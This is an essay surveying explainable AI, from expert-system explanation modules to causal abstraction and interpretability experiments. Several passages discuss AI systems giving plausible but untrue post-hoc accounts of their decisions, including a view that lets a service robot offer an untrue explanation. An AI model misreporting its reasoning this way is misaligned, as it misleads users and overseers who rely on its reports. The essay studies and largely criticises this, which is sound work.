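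In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris describes how the recommendation arises. The program has a definition under which a change makes code easier to maintain if the new command has a more general use than the old one. It also has the facts about SETQ and SETF, and it records how it combined them with the definition. Paris concedes that some readers may not think this change makes code easier to maintain. She sees that as a reason to reveal the rationale, since a user who can see a doubtful premise can reject the advice. A justification written to be as persuasive as possible might have left the premise out.

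### Building the explanation separately

In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, Wick and Thompson (1992) complained that existing explanations were little more than traces, so they suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They proposed that a separate problem-solving process construct the explanation.

Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, distinguishes the line of reasoning, which is the path the expert system followed to its conclusion, from the line of explanation. A second program constructs the line of explanation afterwards by looking for plausible connections between the parts of the reasoning available to it. If the real method is too complicated for a user, this program can instead present one that is easier to understand.

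Wick and Thompson built a prototype called REX. According to Lacave and Díez, the expert system passed clues about its reasoning to a filter, which selected some of them. An explanation module then used its own knowledge of the subject to find concepts that would justify those clues, and another module turned the result into English. The final text could therefore include arguments that the expert system had not used to solve the problem.

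Wick defends this by comparing it with what human experts do. People do not remember every step they took to solve a problem, so when asked how they did it, they combine what they remember with other knowledge, such as textbook material. He suggests that the freedom to do this may be partly why human explanations are so good.

But experts have to reconstruct their reasoning because their memories are incomplete, and a computer can store every step. The comparison with human experts works better as an argument about clarity. Listeners benefit when experts leave out and rearrange steps, but this does not show that they benefit from steps that never occurred.

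The lender's model refuses everyone in one postcode. Suppose the explanation module receives only the applicant's low income and the model's refusal. It also has general information that people with low incomes find loans harder to repay. It could then construct a short, sensible but false path from her income to her refusal. A filter that let the postcode through would make this less likely. The risk depends on how much information the module receives about the case and whether it has to use it.

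Wick also thought reconstruction could be useful even when it did not match the original reasoning. People often discover a mistake while explaining their work to somebody else. An expert system might likewise try to justify a rule it had learned from experience, find that the justification failed in certain cases, and change the rule. The difference between the line of reasoning and the line of explanation can thus reveal what the reasoning missed.

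His paper reports on a 1993 workshop where most participants accepted that explanation was a primary task for an expert system, on the same level as solving the problem. The same proposal had caused heated arguments at workshops in 1988 and 1990. The participants thought reconstruction could replace access to the system's own method for some classes of user when the question was comparative, such as "why not?", but they acknowledged that this raised difficult issues.

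A few years later, Barzilay, McCullough and colleagues criticised both approaches in *A New Approach to Expert System Explanations*. Developers had not been eager to adopt the framework that Swartout and his colleagues had built, because it made them write down abstract principles that the program did not need for its main job. REX left the expert system unchanged, but it had to redo much of the reasoning to find its own path to the same conclusion.

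They instead gave the expert system a form to fill in as it worked, and tried this on a program that recommends security measures for computer systems. A specialist in communication first worked out which concepts people use to explain such recommendations, such as a defence preventing a kind of damage. Whenever the expert system reached a conclusion, it entered the relevant items under these concepts. Other software then turned the entries into text, either as a full paragraph or as a short sentence with links to further questions.

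The content of these explanations came from the program's actual run and could appear in more than one form, but someone had decided in advance what the form would leave out. In the program's reasoning, "prevents" related five things, including the places where a defence works and the kinds of damage that disable it. In the explanation, it related only the defence and the damage it prevents. A user would read a true statement but might not learn of a condition the recommendation depended on.

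### From expert systems to learned models

All of these researchers could assume that a system contained readable reasoning. That assumption did not hold for neural networks, because a trace of a network is a long list of numbers, and no programmer had a medical or financial reason for each weight.

In *Why did you do that?*, Sheh (2017) connects the two periods by reviewing ways of generating the knowledge that explanations need, from early expert systems to robots that learn by imitation. Sheh argues that decision trees are particularly suitable. A decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no tests that ends in an answer, and an algorithm can learn one from data. Sheh's example is a robot that learned to drive over rough terrain.

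Sheh also sorted explanations into categories in 2017. *A Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sridharan and Meadows, 2019) lists five: teaching, introspective tracing, introspective informative, post-hoc and execution. It also reports three depths, depending on whether an explanation covers the attributes a model uses, how it uses them, or how the model came about. The five categories mix several criteria. "Teaching" describes a purpose and "post-hoc" describes an origin, so an explanation could apparently be both.

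Sheh and Monteath later replaced the list with three separate dimensions. Their paper appeared as a preprint in February 2026, but its newest references are from 2018. They are therefore describing the field as it was around 2018 when they write that most explanation methods were post-hoc, or that researchers had largely forgotten certain kinds of explanation.

### Source, Depth and Scope

Sheh and Monteath intended their scheme for people who have to decide what kind of explanation an application needs before anyone chooses a machine-learning method.

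**Source** ranges from introspective explanations to post-hoc rationalisations, Sheh and Monteath's term for explanations from an outside observer or a separate module. They believe that only one explanation truly matches the decision process, a view others dispute, and that this is the purely introspective one. They warn that a post-hoc rationalisation may hold only near the cases it was derived from, and that the only general way to find where it fails is to keep testing the system.

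Post-hoc rationalisation is a narrower category than post-hoc explanation. An engineer who calculates gradients inside a network after it has made a decision is producing a post-hoc explanation, but Sheh and Monteath regard some explanations of this kind as partly introspective because they use information from within the network. They take the same view of networks that learn to explain during training, citing *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) as an example. The operation that produces the explanation may not be the one that produced the decision, but the two may share some of the network's intermediate representations. A similar doubt applies to language models that explain their own answers.

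**Depth** is how much the explanation covers. An attribute explanation covers how the model used the details of the case. The simplest kind, such as a heatmap or a list of importance scores, only identifies the attributes that mattered. A fuller one describes how the model used them, including where the boundary between one decision and another lies. A model explanation also covers how the model arose from training data and background knowledge.

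Sheh and Monteath give the example of an autonomous military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. The people in charge would want to know which parts of the image misled it and what in its training caused the mistake. The second answer might reveal where else the system would go wrong. XPLAIN offered explanations at this depth in 1983, giving both a rule and the medical knowledge behind it.

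**Scope** is what the explanation is for. A justification concerns a particular decision or group of decisions. A teaching explanation helps someone understand the system more generally, for instance by presenting other cases that the system treats as similar or describing the differences between two classes. Sheh and Monteath found that the literature had mostly neglected teaching explanations. They thought a survey by Biran and Cotton (2017), *Explanation and Justification in Machine Learning*, came closest to recognising the distinction.

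The lender's case shows how the dimensions combine. Suppose also that the model learned its postcode rule from old loan records, and that an engineer has those records. The last column is not part of the scheme.

| Account | Source | Depth | Scope | True of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst's rule, "refuse if income is under 40,000" | Post-hoc rationalisation | Attribute use | Teaching | No |
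| The outsider's finding that this applicant's postcode made the difference | Post-hoc rationalisation | Attribute identity | Justification | Yes |
| The engineer's reading of the postcode rule | Introspective | Attribute use | Either | Yes |
| The engineer's account of how the model learned the rule from the records | Introspective | Model | Either | Yes, if the engineer has traced it correctly |

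Because the scheme classifies explanations by where they came from, it gives the analyst's and the outsider's explanations the same source, although one is wrong and the other is right. Someone who needs a true explanation and cannot get an introspective one would also have to test whether the explanation is true, for example by changing the postcode and checking whether the decision changes.

### The complaint about presentation

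Sheh and Monteath conclude that existing definitions of explanation are too narrow and generally concentrate on presentation rather than source. They consider presentation an equally important problem but leave it to other researchers. They attribute the imbalance to writers on XAI urging developers to think of end users as well as themselves. They agree with that advice, but say that engineers and domain experts place greater demands on where the information comes from.

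The published definitions largely support the complaint. Of the fourteen compared earlier, nine require the explanation or its parts to be understandable in some way, while only those from Palacio and colleagues and from Rizzo and colleagues clearly tie its content to the model. In the expert-system literature, Lacave and Díez define explaining as presenting something so that the recipient understands it better and finds that it meets their expectations. Their detailed list of an explanation's properties covers its content, how the system communicates it and how it adapts to the user, but not where the content comes from. They knew of REX when they wrote the list, and REX's explanations could contain arguments the system had never used.

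The complaint is less fair to definitions based on cause. These do neglect the source, but not because of a preoccupation with the audience. Lewis's definition, for instance, requires an explanation to be true, which has nothing to do with how it is presented.

The complaint also doesn't apply to Moore and Paris, who put the source first on their list. Sheh and Monteath say that a 1993 chapter by Swartout and Moore had already used "fidelity" for the distinction between introspective explanations and post-hoc rationalisations. They add a way of choosing the source to suit the application, whereas Moore and Paris had required the same source for every expert system.

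### Which applications need which source?

Sheh and Monteath's example of an undemanding application is a service robot that surprises its owner by behaving differently than expected. An explanation should help the owner's expectations match the robot's behaviour again, so that the owner is comfortable with the robot and can use it well. Sheh and Monteath do not think the explanation needs to be introspective. They even suggest that it may be better to choose an explanation the user will understand or accept over a true one, provided that it plausibly accounts for the robot's behaviour in the situations where people are likely to see it.

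The dimensions can combine in unexpected ways. If somebody asks the robot why it took the long way around the building, it might answer that Fred told it to go that way last week. This answer has the depth of a model explanation because it refers to how the robot learned its behaviour. But Sheh and Monteath count its source as post-hoc rationalisation, because the robot draws on all its stored experience to explain the decision afterwards and may not have used its memory of Fred's instruction when it chose the route.

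Allowing a robot to give an untrue explanation is safe only while its owner uses it in the situations the permission covers. If the robot took the long way because its sensor had failed to detect a doorway, the story about Fred would explain the detour equally well. The owner might then tell the robot to ignore Fred, and it would still miss the doorway. Sheh and Monteath recognise this kind of risk elsewhere in the paper, calling it vital to know whether an explanation is introspective before using it to correct a fault. But the owner may not know there is a fault until given a true explanation.

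Forensic and compliance work is at the other extreme. It includes investigating accidents with self-driving cars and checking whether a system respects privacy law. Sheh and Monteath's definitions make clear that the source should be introspective and the depth that of a model explanation, although their discussion of these uses accidentally swaps the names of two dimensions. The scope may be justification, if investigators want the true reason for one decision, or teaching, if they want to know what the system will do in general. Sheh and Monteath advise extreme caution in using methods that cannot provide such explanations, because anyone checking a system that uses these methods has to rely partly on statistics about its behaviour.

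They also observe that the presentation may matter least in this application. An investigator has a strong reason to understand the system and will work through material that a customer would never read. A robot's owner needs a clear answer and may be content with an approximate source. The applicant whom the lender refused has no training in reading models but may want to contest the decision, so she needs information as reliable as the investigator's in a form as simple as the robot owner's.

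### Does "introspective" bring presentation back in?

Sheh and Monteath require an introspective explanation to come from the decision-making process itself and to retain symbolic meaning. They need the second condition because the first is too easy to meet. Any program on an ordinary computer could meet it by printing the contents of its memory after every instruction, but for any serious problem this would be as useless as a printout of a network's weights.

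A memory dump contains, in principle, everything an engineer would need to write a clear explanation. It lacks selection, a suitable level of detail and names that a person would recognise, which are all matters of presentation. The old Digitalis Advisor shows that changing a name can be enough to turn an introspective explanation into something like a dump. Its trace contained the phrase "factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia" because a programmer had given a variable that name. Had the programmer called it X17, the program would have recommended the same doses by the same steps, but a doctor could not have understood the trace.

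The meaning in that trace also came from outside the computation, from the programmer, who knew what the number stood for. With a learned model, there may be nobody who knows. In that case, the explainer has to supply a meaning from outside without being sure that it fits.

Sheh and Monteath warn that a decision tree is not always a good explanation of itself, and give the example of a boundary of the form y = x. Suppose a lender should approve a loan whenever the applicant's spare monthly income, y, is greater than the monthly repayment, x. This rule is simple, but an ordinary decision tree cannot compare income with repayment directly, because it can only compare one input at a time with a fixed number. It has to approximate the diagonal boundary with steps.

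Suppose the tree divides the square into n vertical strips of equal width and, in each strip, approves applicants whose income is above the diagonal's level at the middle of the strip. Across each strip, the diagonal rises from 1/(2n) below this threshold to 1/(2n) above it. The tree misclassifies the applicants in the two right-angled triangles between the diagonal and the threshold, each with two sides of length 1/(2n). Each triangle has area 1/(8n²), so the error is 1/(4n²) per strip and 1/(4n) over all n strips.

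Getting the error down to 1% therefore takes 25 strips. Each strip has an approving and a refusing branch, so the tree has 50 leaves, the points where it gives an answer. Reducing the error to 0.1% takes 500 leaves. Sheh and Monteath compare such a collection of if-then rules to the weights of a neural network, which are just as uninformative to a person, and conclude that the tree supports neither introspective nor teaching explanations on these inputs.

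The conclusion about teaching is convincing, because few people who read 50 rules about fixed amounts would notice that the tree approximates a comparison of income with repayment. The conclusion about introspection is harder to accept. A well-arranged tree with 25 strips needs at most five tests to find an applicant's strip and one more to check her income. If her repayment is 0.49 and her income is 0.70, the explanation is that her repayment was between 0.48 and 0.52 and her income was above 0.50. This explanation is short, comes from the process, and uses terms she understands.

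She doesn't learn that the decision has to do with whether she can afford the loan. But the tree never compared her income with her repayment, so its process contained no such meaning for the explanation to keep. Saying "the model approves people whose income exceeds their repayment" would be much more informative, but false for 1% of applicants. For example, someone with a repayment of 0.485 and an income of 0.49 can just afford the loan, yet the tree refuses her because her income is below 0.50. The more meaningful statement is therefore a surrogate with 99% fidelity, while the rules that sound arbitrary accurately describe how the tree decides.

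The lender can solve this by changing the model but not by improving the presentation, since no rewording makes the 50 rules both short and exactly true. If the lender adds an input for income minus repayment, the tree needs only one test, whether the difference is above zero, and it makes no errors. Because the computation is now simpler, the explanation can be too.

The second condition therefore combines two requirements. One is that a person should be able to understand the explanation, which depends on its names, selection and level of detail, and on who is reading. This brings presentation back into a category meant to describe only the source. The other is that the model should work in terms that suit its subject, which is a property the model has before anybody tries to explain it. A lender that wants both should ask for them separately. If it asks only for an "introspective" explanation,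 a supplier could deliver the tree's 50 rules and claim to have met the requirement, though Sheh and Monteath would disagree.

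## Why require an explanation to match the process behind the output?

Someone who believes a false explanation may wrongly predict what the system will do next, fail to repair it, or accept a decision they should have disputed. Some philosophers also argue that a false account does not explain anything, however useful people find it. These arguments support different requirements. Several show that an explanation should be true of the process but leave open where its content comes from. Others support requiring a particular source, or only requiring that the source be stated.

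### Predicting new cases

Sheh and Monteath compare explaining a decision to fitting a function to a data point. Infinitely many explanations fit any one decision, just as infinitely many functions pass through any one point. Further decisions rule out some explanations, but infinitely many may remain.

Suppose a system returns 0, 1 and 2 for the inputs 0, 1 and 2. The formula f(x) = x fits these results. So does f(x) = x + c·x(x − 1)(x − 2) for any number c, because the added term is zero at all three inputs. At x = 3 the added term is 6c, so the prediction is 3 if c = 0, 9 if c = 1 and −3 if c = −1. The three results don't show that the system works in the simplest way, though most people would choose the simplest formula.

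The argument also assumes that people want explanations partly in order to predict. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *The Logic of Explanation*, held that an explanation is not fully adequate unless somebody who had it in time could have used it to predict the event. "The car turned over because a tyre blew out" fails this test because it leaves out most of what one would need to know to predict the accident. They were especially wary of explaining an action by a motive suggested only afterwards, but they allowed it if one can test for the motive and if general laws connect such motives with such actions.

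This argument supports requiring an explanation to be true only about how outputs depend on inputs. A user who thinks a program multiplies when it actually adds repeatedly will still predict its answers correctly. The argument also doesn't require the explanation to come from an inside source, although such a source has an advantage. For example, someone who reads a program's code can see an instruction that takes effect only on 29 February, which someone testing the program from outside in March has no reason to suspect.

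### Repairing faults

To repair a system, an engineer has to change something that helped to cause the fault, so acting on an explanation that names something else will not fix the fault. For example, lowering an income threshold will not help applicants whom a model refuses because of their postcode. For this reason, Sheh and Monteath want to know an explanation's source before anyone uses it for repairs, though they report no experiment.

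*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how such a mistake could arise. Yavuz gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers, and selected 12 of the model's neurons, the units that make up a neural network. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference. The model needed the selected neurons to answer, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular country. Their values were nearly the same for every question, and replacing them with their values from questions about other countries hardly changed the preference. An engineer who concluded from the first test that these neurons hold what the model knows about each capital, and edited them to correct a wrong one, would probably be editing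 the wrong part of the model.

In this case the mistaken explanation would have come from inside the model, so looking inside does not guarantee a successful repair. The repair argument supports requiring explanations to be true, and often to be more detailed than prediction requires. If a lender can delete the postcode from the model's inputs, it only needs to know that the postcode decides the refusals. But if the engineer has to change the model itself, she needs to know which part uses the postcode and how, and in practice she can rarely find that out without looking inside.

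### Giving reasons to the people affected

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an account that the judge believes describes how the model reached it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful account may be the worst case. The judge would probably question an account that made no sense, but has no reason to question a plausible one. The defendant is also at a disadvantage because he can dispute only the reasons he hears. If the account mentions his past convictions but the model relied on his age, he will spend the hearing disputing a reason the model didn't use.

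Jacovi and Goldberg partly blame researchers who don't state whether their methods aim at plausibility or faithfulness, and they cite evidence that even experts trust explanations too readily. This part of the argument supports disclosure, because a judge who knew that a separate program had written the account without access to the model's reasoning could give it less weight. The defendant needs more than disclosure, because a warning that the stated reasons may be wrong does not tell him the real ones.

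Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) make a similar case in *Explaining in Time* about social robots, which share spaces with people who may ask them to explain their actions. One such robot patrolled a boardwalk near Los Angeles and told people not to litter. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed its buttons to call the police, but the buttons did not do that, and the robot drove on. A robot in this position could explain its tasks and the rules it follows. Arnold and colleagues want each part of such an explanation to correspond to something in the robot's actual decision-making. They call it "crass and manipulative" for a robot to say that it was only trying to help if no norm about helping guided its behaviour.

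They also propose a way to build robots that can meet this standard. In their example, a robot is shopping for its owner at a store that sells a pair of glasses and a watch, and it has enough money for only one. Its designers have given it two goals, written in a formal language. It should leave with as many items as possible, and it should not leave with anything it has not paid for. The second goal has higher priority, so no number of extra items can justify shoplifting. If the owner asks why the robot bought only the glasses, it can cite the rule against shoplifting, which is what actually stopped it from taking the watch.

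Sheh and Monteath would let a service robot give its owner a plausible explanation instead of a true one. Arnold and colleagues accept that people who work alongside a robot sometimes care more about predicting its behavior than explaining it. They conclude that explanation is a lower priority in those cases, not that a different kind of explanation is acceptable.

Their objection to rationalisation is that nothing ties the norm the robot cites to the way it chose its action. Suppose a robot says "I stopped to let the child pass" whenever it stops near a child. The statement is often true, but the robot would say the same thing if its battery had failed, so a listener cannot rely on it even when it is true. A reliable explanation has to change when the real reason changes. One way to ensure this is to take the explanation's content from the process that chose the action. Another is to test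 the robot from outside. A bystander could lead the child away and see whether the robot moves, and would then give a different explanation if the battery had failed. The argument therefore rules out explanations that would be the same whatever the process had been, but not explanations based on careful observation.

### Truth as part of the meaning

According to these practical arguments, false explanations are harmful. Some philosophers of science go further and hold that a false account does not explain anything.

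In Hempel and Oppenheim's theory, an explanation consists of particular facts and general laws from which the event being explained follows logically. For example, when somebody puts a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. This happens because the glass warms and expands first, leaving more room for the mercury, which then warms and expands more than the glass. Hempel and Oppenheim also require all the statements in an explanation to be true.

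They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the statements, but rejected this because evidence changes. An account could be a correct explanation for years and then stop being one when somebody made a new observation. They thought it more natural to say that the account had never been a correct explanation, even though people once had good reason to believe it. This wording does not fully settle whether a false account is an incorrect explanation or no explanation at all, and only the second view is factive.

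An explanation needs to be more than true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that a bird guide can describe a species accurately without explaining anything about it. In another well-known example, one can use the angle of the sun to calculate the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow's length. Both calculations use true facts and laws of nature, but only the first explains its result, because the pole causes the shadow. The philosopher Wesley Salmon drew attention to this asymmetry, and Arnold and colleagues use it to argue that a correlation may let people predict what a robot will do without explaining why.

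Salmon also argued that an explanation describes the causal processes that produced an event. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this view to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what algorithms neural networks have learned. They require explanations to refer to things that exist and to give an unbroken chain of causes. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no chain of causes. "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" gives a chain, but the chain begins with the aether, which does not exist.

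A causal view also separates how something could work from how it does work. A vending machine that accepts only one type of coin might weigh the coins or measure their width. Either method would explain why it accepts genuine coins, but if the machine measures width, the explanation based on weight is false, even if nobody inserts a coin that would reveal the difference. Similarly, a surrogate model shows only how the original model could work until somebody checks whether the original does work that way.

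Not everyone accepts that explanations must be true. Sovrano and Vitali (2021), in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI*, write that an explanation counts as one "regardless of its truth", because some excellent scientific explanations turned out to be false. They follow the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who defines an explanation as an answer intended to produce understanding. They compare five philosophical theories of explanation and find no complete agreement about what an explanation is.

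Ordinary language doesn't settle whether an explanation has to be true. People often speak of false explanations, but it would be odd to say that a false statement explains why something happened. In Sovrano and Vitali's usage, an applicant who is given a false reason for her refusal has received an explanation. She still doesn't know why the model refused her, so anyone who calls the false reason an explanation needs another way to say that it failed to tell her why.

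The argument from meaning supports only the requirement that an explanation be true. Hempel and Oppenheim set no conditions on how a scientist arrives at the statements in an explanation, and a causal chain is the same no matter who describes it.

### Must explanations of black boxes be wrong?

In her paper against explaining black boxes, Rudin argues that such explanations must be wrong somewhere. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

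1. An explanation of a black box is a separate model that is supposed to reproduce what the black box does.
2. If it did so perfectly, it would be equal to the black box, and nobody would need the black box any more.
3. An explanation that people use alongside the black box therefore differs from it in some cases, and is wrong in those cases.

She also argues that an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, so people cannot trust the explanations and therefore cannot trust the black box.

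The first step assumes that an explanation has to cover everything the model does. A surrogate does this because it gives an output for every input, and any of those outputs can be wrong. The explanation "The model refused you because of your postcode" leaves out what the model does with other people's applications, but that omission doesn't make it wrong.

Jacovi and Goldberg's argument for a similar conclusion has the same weakness. They reason that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and so loses information, and they conclude by the pigeonhole principle that it must deviate from that reasoning for some inputs. If there are more possible reasoning processes than short explanations, at least two processes must share an explanation, but that explanation can be true of both. For example, "Your postcode decided it" is true of a model that checks a blacklist of addresses and of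 one that looks up default rates by district. It would be false of one of them only if it added a detail on which they differ.

The second step also does not follow. A surrogate that always matched the black box's outputs could replace it for future decisions, but might still be a false account of how the black box made past decisions. This objection strengthens Rudin's case against surrogates.

If 10% of a lender's explanations are wrong, the usefulness of the other 90% depends on whether anyone knows where the errors are. If the lender knows that they all concern applicants close to the approval cutoff, it can rely on the explanations it gives everyone else. Without that knowledge, each applicant has a one-in-ten chance of getting a wrong explanation and no way to find out whether they did.

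Rudin's argument thus supports requiring explanations to be true, a requirement that surrogates often fail to meet. It would support requiring them to come from a particular source only if reading the model were the only way to get a true explanation, but an outsider can often get one by changing one input at a time.

### Does a process have one correct description?

All these arguments assume that there is a definite process for an explanation to match. The main objection is that any process has many correct descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a scheme by the vision scientist David Marr, which describes an information-processing machine at three levels: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and how its hardware carries out the algorithm. For example, a pocket calculator may be multiplying, adding repeatedly, and switching currents on and off at the same time.

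Even Sheh and Monteath, who think that only one explanation truly matches the decision process, call introspective explanations true "to a particular level of abstraction". That suggests that each level has its own true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who holds that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". They add that the interpreter must also choose how to measure precision, and that both choices depend on the interpreter's goals. If so, the requirement to match the process seems to have no definite meaning until somebody makes those choices.

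The theory of causal abstraction can be used to test a description at any level. According to *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), a high-level description fits a low-level system if intervening on a part of the description has the same effect, once translated between the two levels, as the corresponding intervention on the system.

Suppose a network calculates (a + b) × c, and an investigator thinks that it first adds a and b and then multiplies the sum by c. She also thinks she has found the neuron that holds the sum. She runs the network with a = 1, b = 2 and c = 3, and it returns 9. She then runs it with a = 4, b = 5 and c = 10, and copies the neuron's value into the first run. If she is right, the copied value is 4 + 5 = 9, and the first run should now return 9 × 3 = 27.

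But suppose the network calculates a × c and b × c separately and adds the results, and the neuron holds a × c. The value she copies is then 40, and the network returns 40 + 6 = 46. Her description predicts every ordinary output correctly but fails when she intervenes. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps in which the description and the network give the same output.

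*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a network that is right on all four combinations of two true-or-false inputs but does not fully match the algorithm that is supposed to describe it. The algorithm has two intermediate variables, and each allows 16 swaps, one for every ordered pair of combinations. The network and the algorithm agree on 26 of the 32 swaps, an accuracy of 81.25%.

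Ayonrinde and Jaburi's distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness depends on this difference. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it matches a network's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if it matches the network's intermediate values. Explanatory faithfulness is a matter of degree and holds over a given range of data. It also requires the stages of the explanation to correspond to locatable parts of the network.

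*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) shows that an explanation can be behaviourally faithful without identifying how a network produces its outputs. The researchers trained 30 small networks to report whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones, and all 30 became perfectly accurate. They then looked for the smallest group of units that carried the answer. A group qualified if replacing its values with those from another input changed the network's answer to match that input's in more than 90% of cases. The group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Some of the variation may be due to the 90% threshold, since a group that succeeded 89% of the time would not count. Still, an explanation that matched only the outputs would have been the same for all 30 networks.

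### Several perfect explanations of one network

Causal abstraction can rule out false descriptions, but more than one description may remain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each model has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal structure, which they call its ur-explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual criteria of mechanistic interpretability pick out a single explanation.

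They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough for them to check a very large number of possible explanations.

In one search, they looked for circuits, parts of the network that can do the whole job with the rest removed. They found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical operation, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. In another search, they started from two algorithms for XOR and used interchange interventions to test which neurons corresponded to the algorithms' intermediate steps. They found 159 matches with perfect accuracy,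 including at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the numbers, but the reduction levelled off after four operations. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits, so the whole network has at least that many if it has any.

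The number of circuits is less worrying than it looks, because the circuit test shows only how the network could work, as in the vending machine example. A circuit that could do the task alone is not necessarily the part that did it, and two of the 85 may differ only by a connection that has no effect. The algorithm search is harder to dismiss, because all 159 matches passed the intervention test. According to earlier work reviewed in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), networks sometimes use several algorithms in parallel for the same task. If this network did so, both algorithms could be true of it, and it would be a mistake to present either as the only one. But a network with six hidden neurons is almost certainly not running 159 separate procedures, so many of the matches probably reflect different ways an investigator could assign meanings to the same numbers.

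Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend their view by adapting the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true. Cases where two incompatible algorithms both succeed perfectly are a problem for this defence, because we cannot tell from their success which of them is the true explanation.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks and that larger models may behave differently. Yavuz found a similar problem in three language models of roughly a billion parameters each. The models answered questions that take two steps, such as from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they had when the model answered only the first step. This usually made the model prefer the first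 step's answer ("Simba" in the example) to the final answer ("Scar").

Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For some questions where the full group switched the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each switch it too. This was true of 3 of 10 such questions for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for the third. Someone who found one of these subsets might call it the reason for the answer without knowing about the other. Yavuz inferred the switches from the scores the models gave the two answers and did not confirm them by having the models write out their answers.

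### Degrees and levels

One reply to the objection is to make the requirement a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that anyone will ever find a strictly faithful interpretation, and propose measuring how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for particular inputs, and asking whether that is enough for the purpose. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) uses interchange intervention accuracy as such a measure. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes strict causal abstraction as too rigid for partial or imperfect explanations, and suggests measuring distances between the values that networks compute.

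A graded requirement helps when no explanation is perfect, but it doesn't help to choose between many perfect ones. All 159 matches for the XOR network, for example, have the highest possible score.

Another reply is to make the requirement relative to a stated level. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) calls an algorithm a faithful interpretation of a network only relative to an alignment, which specifies which part of the network corresponds to which variable in the algorithm. If an explainer states the level and the alignment, others can test the explanation. This resolves the case of the pocket calculator, because a description of its currents and a description of its additions no longer compete. It only partly resolves the case of the XOR network, because Méloux and colleagues found incompatible explanations even after fixing what they wanted to explain and how they would simplify it.

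They suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal justification for anything it leaves out. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments. They also doubt that having one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation.

Most of the arguments for requiring a true explanation still hold when there is more than one. Each of the XOR explanations predicts the network's outputs correctly. A defendant who wants to know whether a score depended on his age can get the same answer from several true descriptions of the model, provided they all cover his question. Having several true explanations is a more serious problem for repairs. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce a fault, an engineer who knows about only one will disable it and the fault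 will remain. If she searches by disabling one group at a time, she may find neither, because the other group will keep the output the same. Her explanation therefore has to cover both groups, and she needs a way to check for a third.

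## Why leave the source out of the definition?

Some researchers prefer a loose definition of "explanation" and judge separately whether an explanation is true. A refused applicant, a judge and an engineer all have good reasons to want a true explanation, but the definition doesn't have to require truth for that reason, just as the definition of "map" doesn't require accuracy.

### NIST's four principles

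The clearest example comes from NIST, the US government's measurement institute. Writing for NIST, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning" related to a system's output or process. They propose four principles for explainable systems:

- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
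- **Meaningful.** The intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output, or the system's process, or both.
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle does not require an explanation to be correct, informative or intelligible. Phillips and colleagues made the definition broad so that it would fit many applications. It covers a warning light that flashes in a particular pattern, and the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", in which the first two words explain the last two. By some measures this explanation is not very accurate, because it leaves out why forecasters issued the warning, but a longer one would slow people down.

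This definition allows for inaccurate explanations, so they can be counted. Suppose an auditor checks 200 explanations that a lender sent to applicants and finds that 30 are false. Under NIST's definition, 85% of the lender's explanations were accurate. Under a factive definition, the 30 false letters would not count as explanations, so all of the lender's explanations would be accurate. The auditor would need another word for the full set of 200 to report that 85% were accurate.

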